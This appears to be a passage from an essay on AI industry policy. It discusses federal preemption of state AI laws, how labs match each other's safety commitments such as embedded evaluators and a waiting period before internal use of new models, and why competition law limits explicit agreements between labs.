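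One dispute is whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas, and does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. This bears on late adopters because a company could accept a weak federal rule in exchange for escaping a strong Californian one. Critics who suspect the labs of wanting that trade can check whether a bill overrides stricter state laws, which Amodei's proposal mostly would not do.

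### Matching offers and the limits of competition law

Rival labs have mostly responded to each other's commitments by matching them. Anthropic committed unconditionally to embedded evaluators, Altman promised the same within hours, and OpenAI had agreements in place two months later. Amodei's Race to the Top predicts this behaviour. The companies did not need to negotiate, because each could announce its own step and see whether the other followed. This carried little risk, since a lab that admits evaluators while its rival does not loses some privacy but hardly any competitive advantage.

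Slowing down is riskier, because a lab that waits 90 days before using its new model for research, while its rivals don't wait at all, falls behind by roughly the gap between the leading companies. Anthropic's 14-day wait is small enough to offer first, like the small concessions Osgood recommended making to rivals in an arms race. Anthropic could invite the others to match it and then propose a longer wait.

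An explicit agreement would be quicker, but competitors who agree on how fast to release new products may break competition law. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, because sharing test results or copying a rival's public commitment is usually legally safe, while agreeing on a common speed limit for training looks much more like a cartel restricting output, whatever the motive.

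The distinction affects how a lab can treat a latecomer. A lab can match a rival's public step, and reverse its own step if the rival reverses. It probably cannot join with the other labs to set terms for admitting a latecomer, or to shut one out, unless a government authorises it. It also cannot slow down a rival that declines to match its steps. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei's answer to that problem: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."
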